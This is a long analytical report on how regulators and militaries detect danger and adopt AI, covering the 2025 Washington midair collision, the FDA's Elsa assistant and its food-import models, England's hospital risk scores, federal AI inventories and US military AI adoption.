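This proposal came from the controllers who worked with the route every day, it followed a near-collision, and the FAA had the radar data to check it. Those facts set it apart from many of the proposals the FAA receives, though the right warning is easier to pick out after a crash and the agency can't redraw every chart when asked. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's January 2026 meeting, one speaker said that management "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look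 bad." Board member Michael Graham said of the FAA's data that "it sure doesn't seem like they were doing anything with it."

### The Army didn't know how high its helicopters flew

Military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport. Airlines routinely analyze recorded flight data to check whether crews are following safe practice, but the Army had no such program for its helicopters. It analyzed Black Hawk data only to plan maintenance.

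The Defense Department had required the armed services to set up flight data monitoring unless a cost-benefit analysis showed that it wasn't worthwhile. An Army official told investigators that this was an "unfunded requirement" and that the Secretary of Defense's office had turned down a request for money. An earlier Army project to use flight data, begun in the mid-2010s, had stalled during procurement. The policy was in place for years while daily flying continued without the monitoring, much as in the hospitals that have a monitoring policy but no error rates.

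The Army's other sources of information were just as limited. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. The battalion's safety officer spent about three quarters of his time on occupational safety, and his latest briefing to aircrew had covered slips and falls, cold weather, power lines and wildlife strikes. In November 2024, about two months before the crash, an inspection rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant. The form that crews used to assess a flight's risks didn't explicitly list a collision with a civilian aircraft, according to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026).

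If the Army had checked its helicopters' altitudes, it would probably have found the problem quickly. Half of the flights on that stretch went too high at least once, so a sample of 20 flights would have had more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one that did.

### The cockpit receivers

Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position, with exceptions for the military. They don't have to carry a receiver, known as ADS-B In, that would show their pilots where other aircraft are. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require receivers. In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA responded to one such recommendation by saying that existing rules "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety" and that it would not pursue more rules.

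The NTSB later simulated the alerts a receiver would have given the crew of flight 5342. The first would have come 59 seconds before the collision and included the helicopter's direction, height and distance. The second would have come 35 seconds before the collision. The jet's own system gave a warning only about 20 seconds before the collision, with the words "Traffic, traffic."

However, a different answer in November 2024 would not have saved the flight, because that recommendation concerned air tours and other small passenger operators. It would not have required a receiver on either the airliner or the Army helicopter. The fault lay in the longer refusal to require receivers for everyone. The simulation also can't show what the crew would have done with the extra 39 seconds, though they would have had much more time to look in the right direction.

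The Army had already equipped the helicopter crew with something like a receiver. Their tablets could display nearby traffic and would have given an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the tablets were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, below their normal line of sight, and the alerts didn't play through their helmets. The NTSB thinks it unlikely that the crew were using them to look for traffic.

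### Was AI what was missing?

In March 2025, Chris Rocheleau, who became the FAA's acting head just after the crash, gave Congress the best argument for AI. FlightGlobal reports that he said "tens of millions of pieces" of safety data kept arriving and acknowledged that "something was missed." The agency was turning to machine learning to sort through it all.

AI is most likely to help with analyzing written reports. Pilots and controllers had filed about 189,000 reports related to Washington in three of the reporting systems, over periods of 5 to 13 years. Only 201 described close calls between helicopters and airplanes. After the crash, an AI model sorted the reports and picked out several themes, including evasive maneuvers on the approach to runway 33. No analyst could have read every report, but one could have searched them for the word "helicopter" without AI.

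Analyzing the radar data required even simpler tools. A database query can count how often two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, and a map of the results would have shown where the encounters clustered. The FAA did both kinds of analysis after the crash with data it already had.

In Washington, controllers had already identified where the danger was, and ARIA had already flagged hundreds of encounters automatically. A better detector would have given the same reviewers a better list, and they would still have been checking it for broken rules. There is good reason to use AI elsewhere, because an analyst has to suspect helicopters before searching for them, while software that looks for unusual patterns at hundreds of airports might find a danger that nobody had thought of.

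The FAA had no office that was required to look at the pattern and then either act or explain why not. The yearly route review was an obligation of this kind, but apparently nobody noticed when it didn't happen. A stricter rule might give a named official 90 days to change a route, or publish a reason for keeping it, if helicopters on that route come within 500 feet of airplanes more than once a month. Routes 1 and 4 averaged more than five such encounters a month. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and put all of them in a public database. Outsiders could then see a pattern that the responsible office had missed or ignored.

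### What the FAA's review found

The FAA began using AI tools in February 2025 to look for other airports with a dangerous mix of helicopters and airplanes. Its first target was Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, where many air tours operate. According to FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025), agreements required helicopter operators to avoid the airplanes' corridors but never defined their width or height. Controllers also routinely broke the separation rules because they weren't telling returning tour helicopters and airplanes about each other. OPSGROUP's *The Dangers of Mixed Traffic* suggests normalization of deviance as one explanation.

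Controllers began directing the helicopters more closely and warning pilots of nearby traffic more often. "Proximity events" fell by 30% in three weeks. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, took the quick drop as a sign that "a real hazard existed before the FAA looked at this," according to CTV News' *US Federal Aviation Administration finds safety concerns at Las Vegas airport*.

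He may well be right, but the FAA gave no counts. A fall from 200 events to 140 would almost certainly be real, but a fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance. It is also unclear which measure fell. The FAA's readout refers to aircraft coming close together, while CTV News quotes the agency as saying that collision-avoidance alerts had fallen. The two measures can differ a lot, as they did in Washington.

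The FAA hasn't said which of these problems the AI found, either. Someone could have found the vague agreements by reading them, and the missing warnings by listening to the tower's radio. Perhaps the software mainly helped people decide which airport to visit first. That would still be useful, since the agency had identified 10 hotspots around the country and couldn't examine them all at once.

The second area was Los Angeles, where the airports at Van Nuys and Burbank are less than 10 miles apart. In 2025, the FAA tried lowering the traffic pattern around Van Nuys by 200 feet. Preliminary data showed fewer collision-avoidance alerts for airplanes landing at Burbank, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026. This is a better model than Las Vegas because the agency tested a specific change before adopting it.

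### What had changed by the end of 2026

The FAA changed flight procedures quickly after the crash. It restricted helicopters near Reagan National within two days and permanently closed the dangerous part of Route 4 about six weeks later. It has since suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near busy airports nationwide, going further than the NTSB had recommended. In December 2025, it announced a Safety Integration Office and a single agency-wide risk management program, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. These could fill the role of the missing office if they have the authority to change a route.

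Changes that needed new rules or equipment went more slowly. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* that in September 2026 the NTSB rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations. The FAA had not agreed to require receivers. It had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was still working on six major ones. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act on receivers by itself but would prefer direction from Congress.

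Congress has come close to giving it. The Senate unanimously passed one bill in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House then passed its own bill by 396 to 10 in April 2026. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), negotiators announced a compromise on December 7 that would require receivers on civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, with exceptions for high-security missions. Aircraft owners would have until the end of 2031 to comply. The bill would also create an FAA office to coordinate airspace safety with the Defense Department. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reports that Congress had not passed the bill as of December 8.

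### Was there a good reason to wait?

Delay protects people when a change is hard to undo, someone gathers evidence in the meantime, the existing safeguard works, and the total harm of waiting is small. For Route 4, none of these conditions held. The FAA updates its helicopter charts every 56 days, so it could have closed the stretch beside the airport and reopened it later. It gathered plenty of data during the delay, but nobody analyzed them to decide what to do about the route. The safeguard depended on pilots finding the right airplane in the dark, with as little as 75 feet to spare. The wait lasted more than 11 years after the 2013 near-collision, and each close encounter put a full airliner at risk.

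Closing the route did create a problem for police and medical helicopters, which needed another way through, and the NTSB asked the FAA to give them one. The FAA could have weighed that problem at any time. It could also have closed the route only while airplanes were using runway 33, as the NTSB first recommended after the crash.

The case for waiting was stronger for receivers than for the route. Fitting them to thousands of aircraft is expensive, owners can't get the money back, and better collision-avoidance systems were on the way. But the FAA wasn't running a trial to settle the question, and the existing safeguards near the ground were no better a reason to wait than they had been with the route. A reasonable regulator might have started with airliners and helicopters at the few airports where they share airspace most.

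American railroads had a similar delay with positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain kinds of collision or derailment. The NTSB first recommended automatic train control after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Congress didn't require it until 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The railroads finished installing it in December 2020, about half a century after the first recommendation.

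Train control needed equipment on locomotives and along tens of thousands of miles of track. The federal railroad regulator estimated that it would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth, although that estimate was open to dispute. Train control is therefore a much better comparison for the receivers than for Route 4, which needed only a new chart. The railroads' experience also suggests that the 2031 date for receivers may slip. Congress gave the railroads until the end of 2015 and then extended the deadline, and the aviation bill would already let some operators apply for up to two extra years.

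## Regulators: quick to adopt writing assistants, slower to change how they detect danger

The FAA's software flagged hundreds of risky encounters near Washington, and nobody acted on the pattern. Another US safety regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave its entire staff an AI writing assistant in June 2025, and most of them were using it by December. The FDA has been slower to adopt AI for finding danger, although it was already testing machine learning on food imports six years before the assistant arrived. It also has better evidence that the import models work than that the assistant does.

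### Elsa's first eighteen months

The FDA decides which drugs and medical devices Americans can buy, inspects the factories that make them, and oversees most of the food supply. Its assistant, Elsa, runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. At the launch, the FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarizing that could condense reports of side effects, compare product labels and write code for databases. The agency also said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets, but it gave no figures on what inspectors found at those sites.

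FDA Commissioner Marty Makary promoted Elsa by saying of one reviewer that "what took him two to three days, now takes six minutes." Two working days are 16 hours, so the tool would have made that task 160 times as fast. Makary's story doesn't include how long the reviewer took to check the result. If checking took two hours, the task would be about eight times as fast, which is still a large gain.

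Staff gave mixed accounts. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, quotes a reviewer who uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and found only two minor mistakes when checking the answers. Two senior officials found that Elsa named the wrong FDA commissioner because its information ended in April 2024. Of six current and former employees CNN spoke to in July 2025, three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

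The health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied partly on people who had never used the current version. Makary said he hadn't heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). The accounts may all be accurate, since a model is less likely to make things up when it answers from a document the user has uploaded than when it has to recall the scientific literature. But a handful of interviews can't establish an error rate for either task.

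By December 2025, more than 70% of FDA staff had voluntarily used Elsa, according to internal data the agency cited. That figure is weak evidence of how much staff rely on Elsa, since someone who tidied one email might count the same as someone who summarized side-effect reports every day. The agency also gave all employees AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Its list of possible uses for them included inspections and monitoring products already on sale.

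The FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, along with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of data on applications and submissions. Staff had previously uploaded documents to Elsa themselves, but "now, Elsa sits on top of our data," said Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer. For example, a reviewer assessing an implant could search earlier approvals, trial results and injury reports together.

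The FDA says its experts verify Elsa's inputs, analysis and output. This checking requires staff, but the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

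The FDA has also lost the people who led its AI work. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left by July 2026. That month, a former FDA official quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) said it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are." *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency was again under an acting commissioner in December. Keeping a tool accurate requires someone in charge for years, more than any other stage of adoption does.

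### What the FDA has measured

| Use of AI or shared data | Start | Published result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa, for reading and writing | June 2025 | Over 70% of staff had used it by December 2025 | Uptake |
| Answering public requests for records | Not given | About 85% more efficient | Labor saved |
| One system for reports of side effects | March 2026 | About $120 million saved over five years (projected) | Cost |
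| Choosing sites for one-day inspections | April 2026 | About 46 visits in the first month, most finding no problem | Conditions at low-risk sites |
| Choosing food imports to test | 2019 | Violations found at 2 to 5 times the usual rate | Danger found |

Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) reports the figure for records requests, which an FDA official gave at a 2026 conference. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Launches Unified Platform for Adverse Event Reports* (2026) is the source for the side-effect system's savings.

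That system replaces seven databases. When it launched, the FDA acknowledged that the old ones had "created blind spots" in its monitoring of products on sale. Combining the databases should help an analyst who suspects, say, that a drug and a device are causing the same injury. But the AI tools the FDA lists for the system include ones that redact private details and digitize paper reports. These can get a report to the analyst sooner, though somebody still has to notice the pattern. To show that the system improves detection, the FDA would have to count the hazards it found with the system and measure how much earlier it found them.

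### Food imports: the older tool with the better evidence

About 15 million lines of food shipments entered the United States in 2023, far more than inspectors could test. In 2019, the FDA tested machine learning on past records of imported seafood. From February to July 2021, it ran the model at all 328 ports of entry, where the model recommended within seconds whether to take a sample. Another trial began in August 2022, and the FDA expected it to finish in late 2023 (FDA 2022, an update on the seafood pilot). The FDA thus expected to spend about four years on trials of the import model, whereas it took its writing assistant, Elsa, from version 1.0 to 4.0 in eleven months.

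The slides in FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* describe how the agency tested its growing set of import models. It first trained them on 80% of its historical records and tested them on the other 20%. It then compared their predictions with the results of new samples, without letting the predictions influence what inspectors chose. Finally, it showed the predictions to field staff and compared the results with the usual violation rate. The second step is a silent trial, a precaution hospitals can also take with a sepsis alarm.

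In the silent trial, samples that the models would have chosen broke the rules 2 to 5 times as often as usual. Results were at least as good once staff could see the predictions.

Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 shipments and normally finds 20 contaminated ones. If a model triples the hit rate and staff use it to choose every sample, the laboratory finds 60. If they use it to choose only a third of the samples, the laboratory finds about 33. The FDA reported that the share of samples chosen using the models rose, but didn't give the final share, so the gain across all imports is unclear.

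The agency credited the models with finding 175 samples that broke the rules, from 68 million kilograms of food. It estimated that this had spared 13.6 million people from harm, assuming half-kilogram servings and a 10% chance of illness from each. That is nearly 78,000 people per sample, which isn't believable. The estimate assumes that every serving in a shipment was dangerous and that nobody would otherwise have stopped any of it. The food's declared value of $7.3 million also works out to 11 cents a kilogram, so either the value or the weight is probably wrong. The hit rate is much better evidence than the estimate of illnesses prevented.

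The models can also direct inspectors to places they have never looked. Inspectors had never sampled 35% of the supply chains that the models predicted would break the rules. Predictions about these unsampled chains are less certain, because the models were trained on data from the chains that inspectors had chosen to test. Sampling some shipments at random would show whether the models are missing a danger that inspectors have always missed.

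### Can a clean inspection show that the AI works?

In April 2026, the FDA began piloting one-day inspections of lower-risk sites. Makary said "our AI is identifying" them (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings*, 2026). When it announced the pilot, the agency reported about 46 visits by late April, most of which found nothing that needed action (FDA, 2026). This could mean the AI sorts sites well, or just that "low-risk facilities really are low-risk" (FDA Law Blog, *One Day at a Time*, 2026).

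If nine in ten eligible sites would pass, about 41 of 46 sites picked at random by the FDA would pass, which also counts as "most". To learn whether the AI helps, the agency would also need to visit some randomly chosen sites, without telling the inspectors which ones were chosen at random.

The visits could still be useful for finding dangerous factories that the risk model rated as safe. That is the worst mistake such a model can make, and an agency that inspects only high-risk sites will rarely discover it. Some one-day visits ran longer because inspectors found significant problems. If the FDA records how often that happens and why the model missed those sites, it will have the kind of evidence about misses that hospitals usually lack. In the spring, the agency was still developing its measures of success, but it had named the rate of these extensions as one of them.

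AI plays a smaller role at inspection sites. FDA officials at the 2026 conference described it as good at spotting unusual patterns in imports or in food adulterated for profit, but not as something inspectors can rely on in real time during a visit.

### England: a risk score that couldn't find the worst hospitals

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care homes, changed how it looked for danger well before the current wave of AI. From 2013, its Intelligent Monitoring tool used fixed statistical rules, rather than machine learning, to combine many measures of each NHS hospital trust into a risk score. The CQC used this score to help decide where to inspect first.

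Alex Griffiths and colleagues tested the tool in *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2017) by comparing its scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors later gave. When they split the trusts into high and low risk, 11 of the high-risk trusts performed well and 43 of the low-risk ones performed poorly. The tool was right about 48% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Its highest risk band included only 6 of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "inadequate". Some of the disagreement may be due to inspectors' errors, but the tool gave the CQC little guidance despite its early start.

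In June 2025 the British government announced a more ambitious successor, an AI early-warning system that would search hospital databases and staff reports for signs of unsafe care and prompt the CQC to inspect. A related system for maternity care, due that November, would flag unusual rates of stillbirth, newborn death and brain injury.

Fresher data should help, but the rarity of events like stillbirths limits how early a warning can come. Suppose each of 120 maternity units expects 16 stillbirths a year, or 1.3 a month, and the system flags any unit with four or more in a month. It would flag five or six safe units every month by chance alone. A unit whose stillbirth rate had risen by half would have only a 14% chance of being flagged in a given month. The system could do better by adding up evidence over several months, but its warnings would come later. If the CQC sent inspectors after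 every monthly flag, its staff would soon develop the same alarm fatigue as the nurses.

### What is particular to regulators

Regulators are usually blamed more for errors people can see than for dangers they missed. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The same incentive affects agencies that answer to politicians. If a model sends inspectors to a clean factory, the owner can complain to a member of Congress, but if it passes over a dirty one, the people who fall ill may never learn why. A writing assistant exposes the agency to less blame, because a reviewer who catches an invented study can delete it before anyone outside sees it.

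A tool that finds danger also leaves a record of it, so a regulator that does nothing about a software warning on a factory will look worse after an accident than one that never had the warning. This may discourage agencies from looking for danger. Once an accident has happened, the incentive reverses, as the FAA's quick action after the Washington crash suggests.

Regulators also depend on data from the companies they regulate. The FDA's import models need accurate registrations, product codes and manufacturers' addresses. The agency treats missing or inconsistent entries as warning signs, but this stops working once a dishonest importer learns to submit complete, consistent ones. Honest companies adapt too. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises clients to check how "AI-ready" their submissions are, including whether terms are consistent and conclusions trace back to the data. This could also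 make a human reviewer's job easier, but the FDA can't assume a model will stay accurate on documents written with the model in mind. One-day inspections offer a partial check, since they compare what a site registered with what it does.

Finally, American judges can overturn a regulator's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the regulator can't give adequate reasons for it, and citing a model's output is unlikely to be enough. So the FDA chose models built from many small decision trees, along with a method that shows how much each fact about a shipment raised or lowered its predicted risk. The FDA acknowledges in its slides that deep learning is often more accurate but harder to explain.

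This is less of an obstacle to finding danger than it seems, because a tool used to choose what to inspect needs less legal justification than one used to determine who has broken the law. The import model only recommends which food to sample, and the laboratory result then provides the evidence for rejecting it.

These incentives may not be the main reason Elsa spread faster. An agency can switch on a general assistant for everyone at once, but an import model needs years of test results, cleaned data and a connection to the systems at each port. The commissioner also set a deadline for Elsa. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare general assistants and detection models that had similar backing and took similar effort to install.

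### The wider US government

US agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, up 69% from 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the official total at 3,611, up 105% from 2024. The growth rates differ because the official comparison starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' figures start from about 2,130.

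Neither rate measures adoption very well. Some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and others listed one tool several times. Listed uses at the FDA rose by 148% in 2025, but Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS* says new reporting rules may explain some of the growth across the health department. Among the uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet in operation. The Defense Department doesn't have to report its AI uses.

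Five large agencies account for more than half of the total. In 2025, large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, midsize ones 48 and small ones 5. A small agency needs fewer tools, but it may also be unable to spare anyone to try them out.

Brookings attributes the slow parts of adoption to a shortage of specialists, fear of risk, and rules written for software that rarely changes. Fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mention AI. Budgeting begins 18 months before the financial year, so the tool an agency planned to buy may be obsolete by the time the year starts. An agency that wants to survey the public about a tool can wait six to nine months for permission. Technologists who got beyond a pilot often credited a supervisor who had explicitly allowed them to experiment.

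Many of the uses in the inventories are for back-office work, but 54% of those at the Justice Department and 36% at Homeland Security support law enforcement, so the inventories don't support a simple split between paperwork and detection. Agencies with a mission to find wrongdoers apparently don't find it so hard to use AI for that purpose. It is harder to tell whether they use it safely. More than 85% of the "high-impact" uses already in operation (those that are the main basis for a decision with serious consequences) lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risk. An agency may have run a test without reporting it, or may have a policy that nobody follows, the decoupling seen in some hospitals.

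### The argument that government is falling behind

Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, thinks slow adoption is itself a danger. Its paper *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) starts from the premise that the US government lags behind the private sector. Private job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public ones, and public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. This evidence predates Elsa. An agency where 70% of staff have used an assistant no longer looks far behind in its use of assistants, though the inventories can't be used to compare the two sectors because they don't cover private companies.

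Forethought also expects the gap to grow. Old computer systems, low pay for specialists and slow purchasing will persist, while companies that use AI well will gain money and experience that help them use it better. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, the gap will widen even if the delay stays constant.

That last step depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose AI doubles in capability every year and the government is always two years behind. The absolute gap also doubles each year, but companies' tools are always four times as capable as the government's. Oversight gets harder if the absolute gap matters, for instance because companies can do things that the regulator's tools can't recognize, but it need not if a regulator can check work with a weaker tool than the one that produced it. Forethought acknowledges that the gap might not grow if AI progress stalls or adoption becomes a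 national priority.

The next premise, that a government slow to adopt AI can't oversee advanced AI, is plausible. Regulators may need software to test models, audit companies without exposing private data, and supervise AI agents that act faster than people can follow. Without it, companies would in effect regulate themselves. But general adoption of AI won't meet this need, because a regulator could give every employee an excellent chatbot and still have no way to test a dangerous model.

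Forethought's last premise is that delay leads to a rush. After a disaster or a sudden change of priorities, agencies would adopt AI with less time for testing, and by then the systems would be more powerful and the suppliers fewer. The Patriot missile system gives this some support, since the Army abandoned its caution about automatic mode under pressure from Iraqi missiles. Elsa is a partial counterexample, because the FDA set an aggressive timetable without waiting for a crisis. Political enthusiasm and staff cuts can therefore also cause haste, and urging agencies to move faster could bring on the rush that Forethought wants to prevent.

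Forethought itself warns that loud calls for adoption may lead agencies to buy weak tools. It recommends measures that would make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring specialists, fixing data systems and building the capacity to test models. It also wants experts on standby to join the government in an emergency, and trained staff who can take over if an automated system fails. These recommendations would still make sense even if the forecast of a growing gap is wrong.

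### Vendors, repeated errors and the value of friction

Critics of rapid adoption can point to dependence on vendors. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses for which Brookings knew the developer. A government may find it awkward to regulate an AI company it relies on for daily work. The FDA moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to Athni, so it wasn't tied to one supplier. But changing models also makes earlier tests out of date, and an agency without its own specialists has to trust the results the new supplier reports.

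AI can also repeat one error across an entire agency. Suppose two reviewers each overlook a warning sign in 10% of files. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1%. If they instead rely on the same AI summary, and it omits the sign in 5% of files, both will miss it in at least 5%, even though the AI misses it less often than either reviewer. Athni similarly worries that an error in HALO's data retrieval could spread through a whole review, and that reviewers who seldom read the original evidence will lose the skill to notice such errors.

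Governments have already made automated mistakes on a large scale. In the Netherlands, tax officials using a risk-scoring system wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that helped bring down the government in 2021. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which did not use advanced AI, applied a crude income-averaging rule to hundreds of thousands of people and sent out unlawful demands for money.

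The most serious objection is that slow government protects people from abuse of power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) notes that officials and soldiers can refuse or delay unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. AI that replaces them might obey such orders. Cheap surveillance would also let a government pursue far more of its opponents. Forethought's two papers are therefore in tension, because the inefficiency that weakens food inspection also makes it harder for a leader to abuse power.

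Forethought proposes strengthening other checks as the friction disappears. It recommends that agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, that software flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee, and that government auditors be able to examine AI used in national security. It also wants models that follow the law even when an official tells them to break it, and better AI for legislators and judges. It acknowledges that some of these rules may slow adoption.

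Logs would be useful at an ordinary regulator too. If the FDA recorded which of Elsa's answers its reviewers had to correct, it could publish an error rate, which no one could calculate from a dozen anonymous interviews. Automatic flagging is harder because, when the danger is rare, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If agencies made a million AI requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a committee would receive about 1,000 false alarms daily. The committee would need its own staff to investigate them and the power to obtain records from the agencies involved.

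## Militaries: fast adoption for targeting, thin capacity for testing

The US Defense Department is exempt from the federal AI inventories, but enough of its record is public to compare two cases. The Army began pairing helicopters with drones in 2006 and was still struggling when it abandoned its main effort in 2025. The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for staff officers and helps them manage targets, had a disappointing first trial in 2020. By early 2026, all 11 US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, had it. The same department paid for both, so lack of money or a general dislike of change can't fully explain the difference.

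### Money and organizational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, argues that how fast a military adopts a new way of fighting depends on its money and its "organizational capital". He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Money matters more when no civilian industry makes the equipment. Organizational capital is the capacity to change how the force recruits, trains, promotes and commands its people. Even a rich country that can raise money quickly can't use it to buy a new officer corps.

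Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, but an air force that already flew bombers could add them without reorganizing. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization. Britain's navy pioneered them, but between the world wars it used their aircraft mainly to scout for and support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies went further in organizing their fleets around carriers, and by 1941 they had the stronger carrier forces.

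Horowitz assesses a military's organizational capital by signs visible before it tries to adopt something: how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. If researchers judged organizational capital by whether adoption succeeded, the theory could not explain that success. The definition of the main task matters because officers who think their job is to fly helicopters will find drones harder to accept than officers who think their job is to find the enemy.

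### Steckler's eight barriers

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) builds on Horowitz's work by sorting the barriers to adoption into eight kinds. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, uses autonomous drones as his main case because they are among the hardest AI systems to adopt. He also considers which barriers would persist through a major war.

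| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition software that fits on small devices does about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Eases, but the hardest problems remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army leaders saw drones as an aid to helicopter pilots | Gives way once the consequences are real |
| Bureaucratic processes | A program promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Mostly gives way |
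| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to go |
| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Persists |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy robot helicopter first flew about a year after its contract, but took six more years to be ready for operations | Speeds up, with a minimum standard left |
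| Integration into units | A warship's captain postponed an AI software update during combat because of doubts about it | Persists |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in one war and up to an hour in another | Shrinks but remains |

Steckler draws on interviews and his own service and doesn't measure how many months each barrier adds. The barriers also overlap. The captain who postponed the update had no doctrine or training to rely on, but better test results might have helped just as much.

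### Helicopters and drones

In 2006, an Army aviation brigade in Iraq teamed Apache attack helicopters with drones. The unit experimented constantly and chose the mix of aircraft each mission needed. Its commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%, which would mean up to three quarters fewer failures. But this is the commander's own figure, and the teams may have been given easier missions.

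The Army didn't build on this way of working. In 2014 it began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone, partly as a stopgap while it retired its scout helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could. It also gave Apache crews more to watch when they already had too much. According to a former Shadow operator, infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset", while aviation units considered it "just a liability". Adoption was misplaced here because the drone didn't suit the aviation units' routine, though it had been useful in the infantry's.

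Horowitz's idea of a narrowly defined task explains the failure better than money does, because the Army already owned the Shadows and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project. An officer in the first squadron to deploy with the pairing said the aim was to give Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality". The Army was asking drone crews to think like helicopter pilots without asking the pilots to change.

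Some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing that the program would end. Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods but clings to the ones it adopts. Officers gained by reporting success, and those in the field had few ways to report failure, so the pairing looked better in official documents than it was in use.

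### The barriers worth keeping

Steckler wants the Pentagon to cut through much of the bureaucracy and take more risks in manufacturing. He would keep testing and human oversight but modernize them, and he would also keep minimum standards for what the military buys. Without such standards, companies don't know what to build, and the services may end up with systems that can't work together.

The US military has been harmed both by fielding equipment too early and by fielding it too late. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, Marines had to rely on a hastily fielded rifle that often failed. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, hundreds of soldiers and Marines died because mine-resistant vehicles were sent years late.

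Steckler proposes matching the amount of testing to the system. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier said of equipment that fails, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, because the next unit can choose another model, but it works less well for software that a whole headquarters depends on.

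Steckler accepts full automation for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city, though the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that missile defense can also kill the wrong people. He wants people to keep making the decisions that involve weighing harm to civilians, and a named person to remain accountable for those decisions.

### Why Maven spread

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. The software, built by the data company Palantir, puts intelligence from many sources on one map and marks objects that AI has detected. It can also suggest courses of action, which people then review.

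The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the test "did not go especially well" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The corps kept going, soldiers and software engineers improved the system together, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting work. A unit that compared the new system with the old one after a single exercise might have dropped it, as hospital wards do when they judge an unfamiliar alarm too early.

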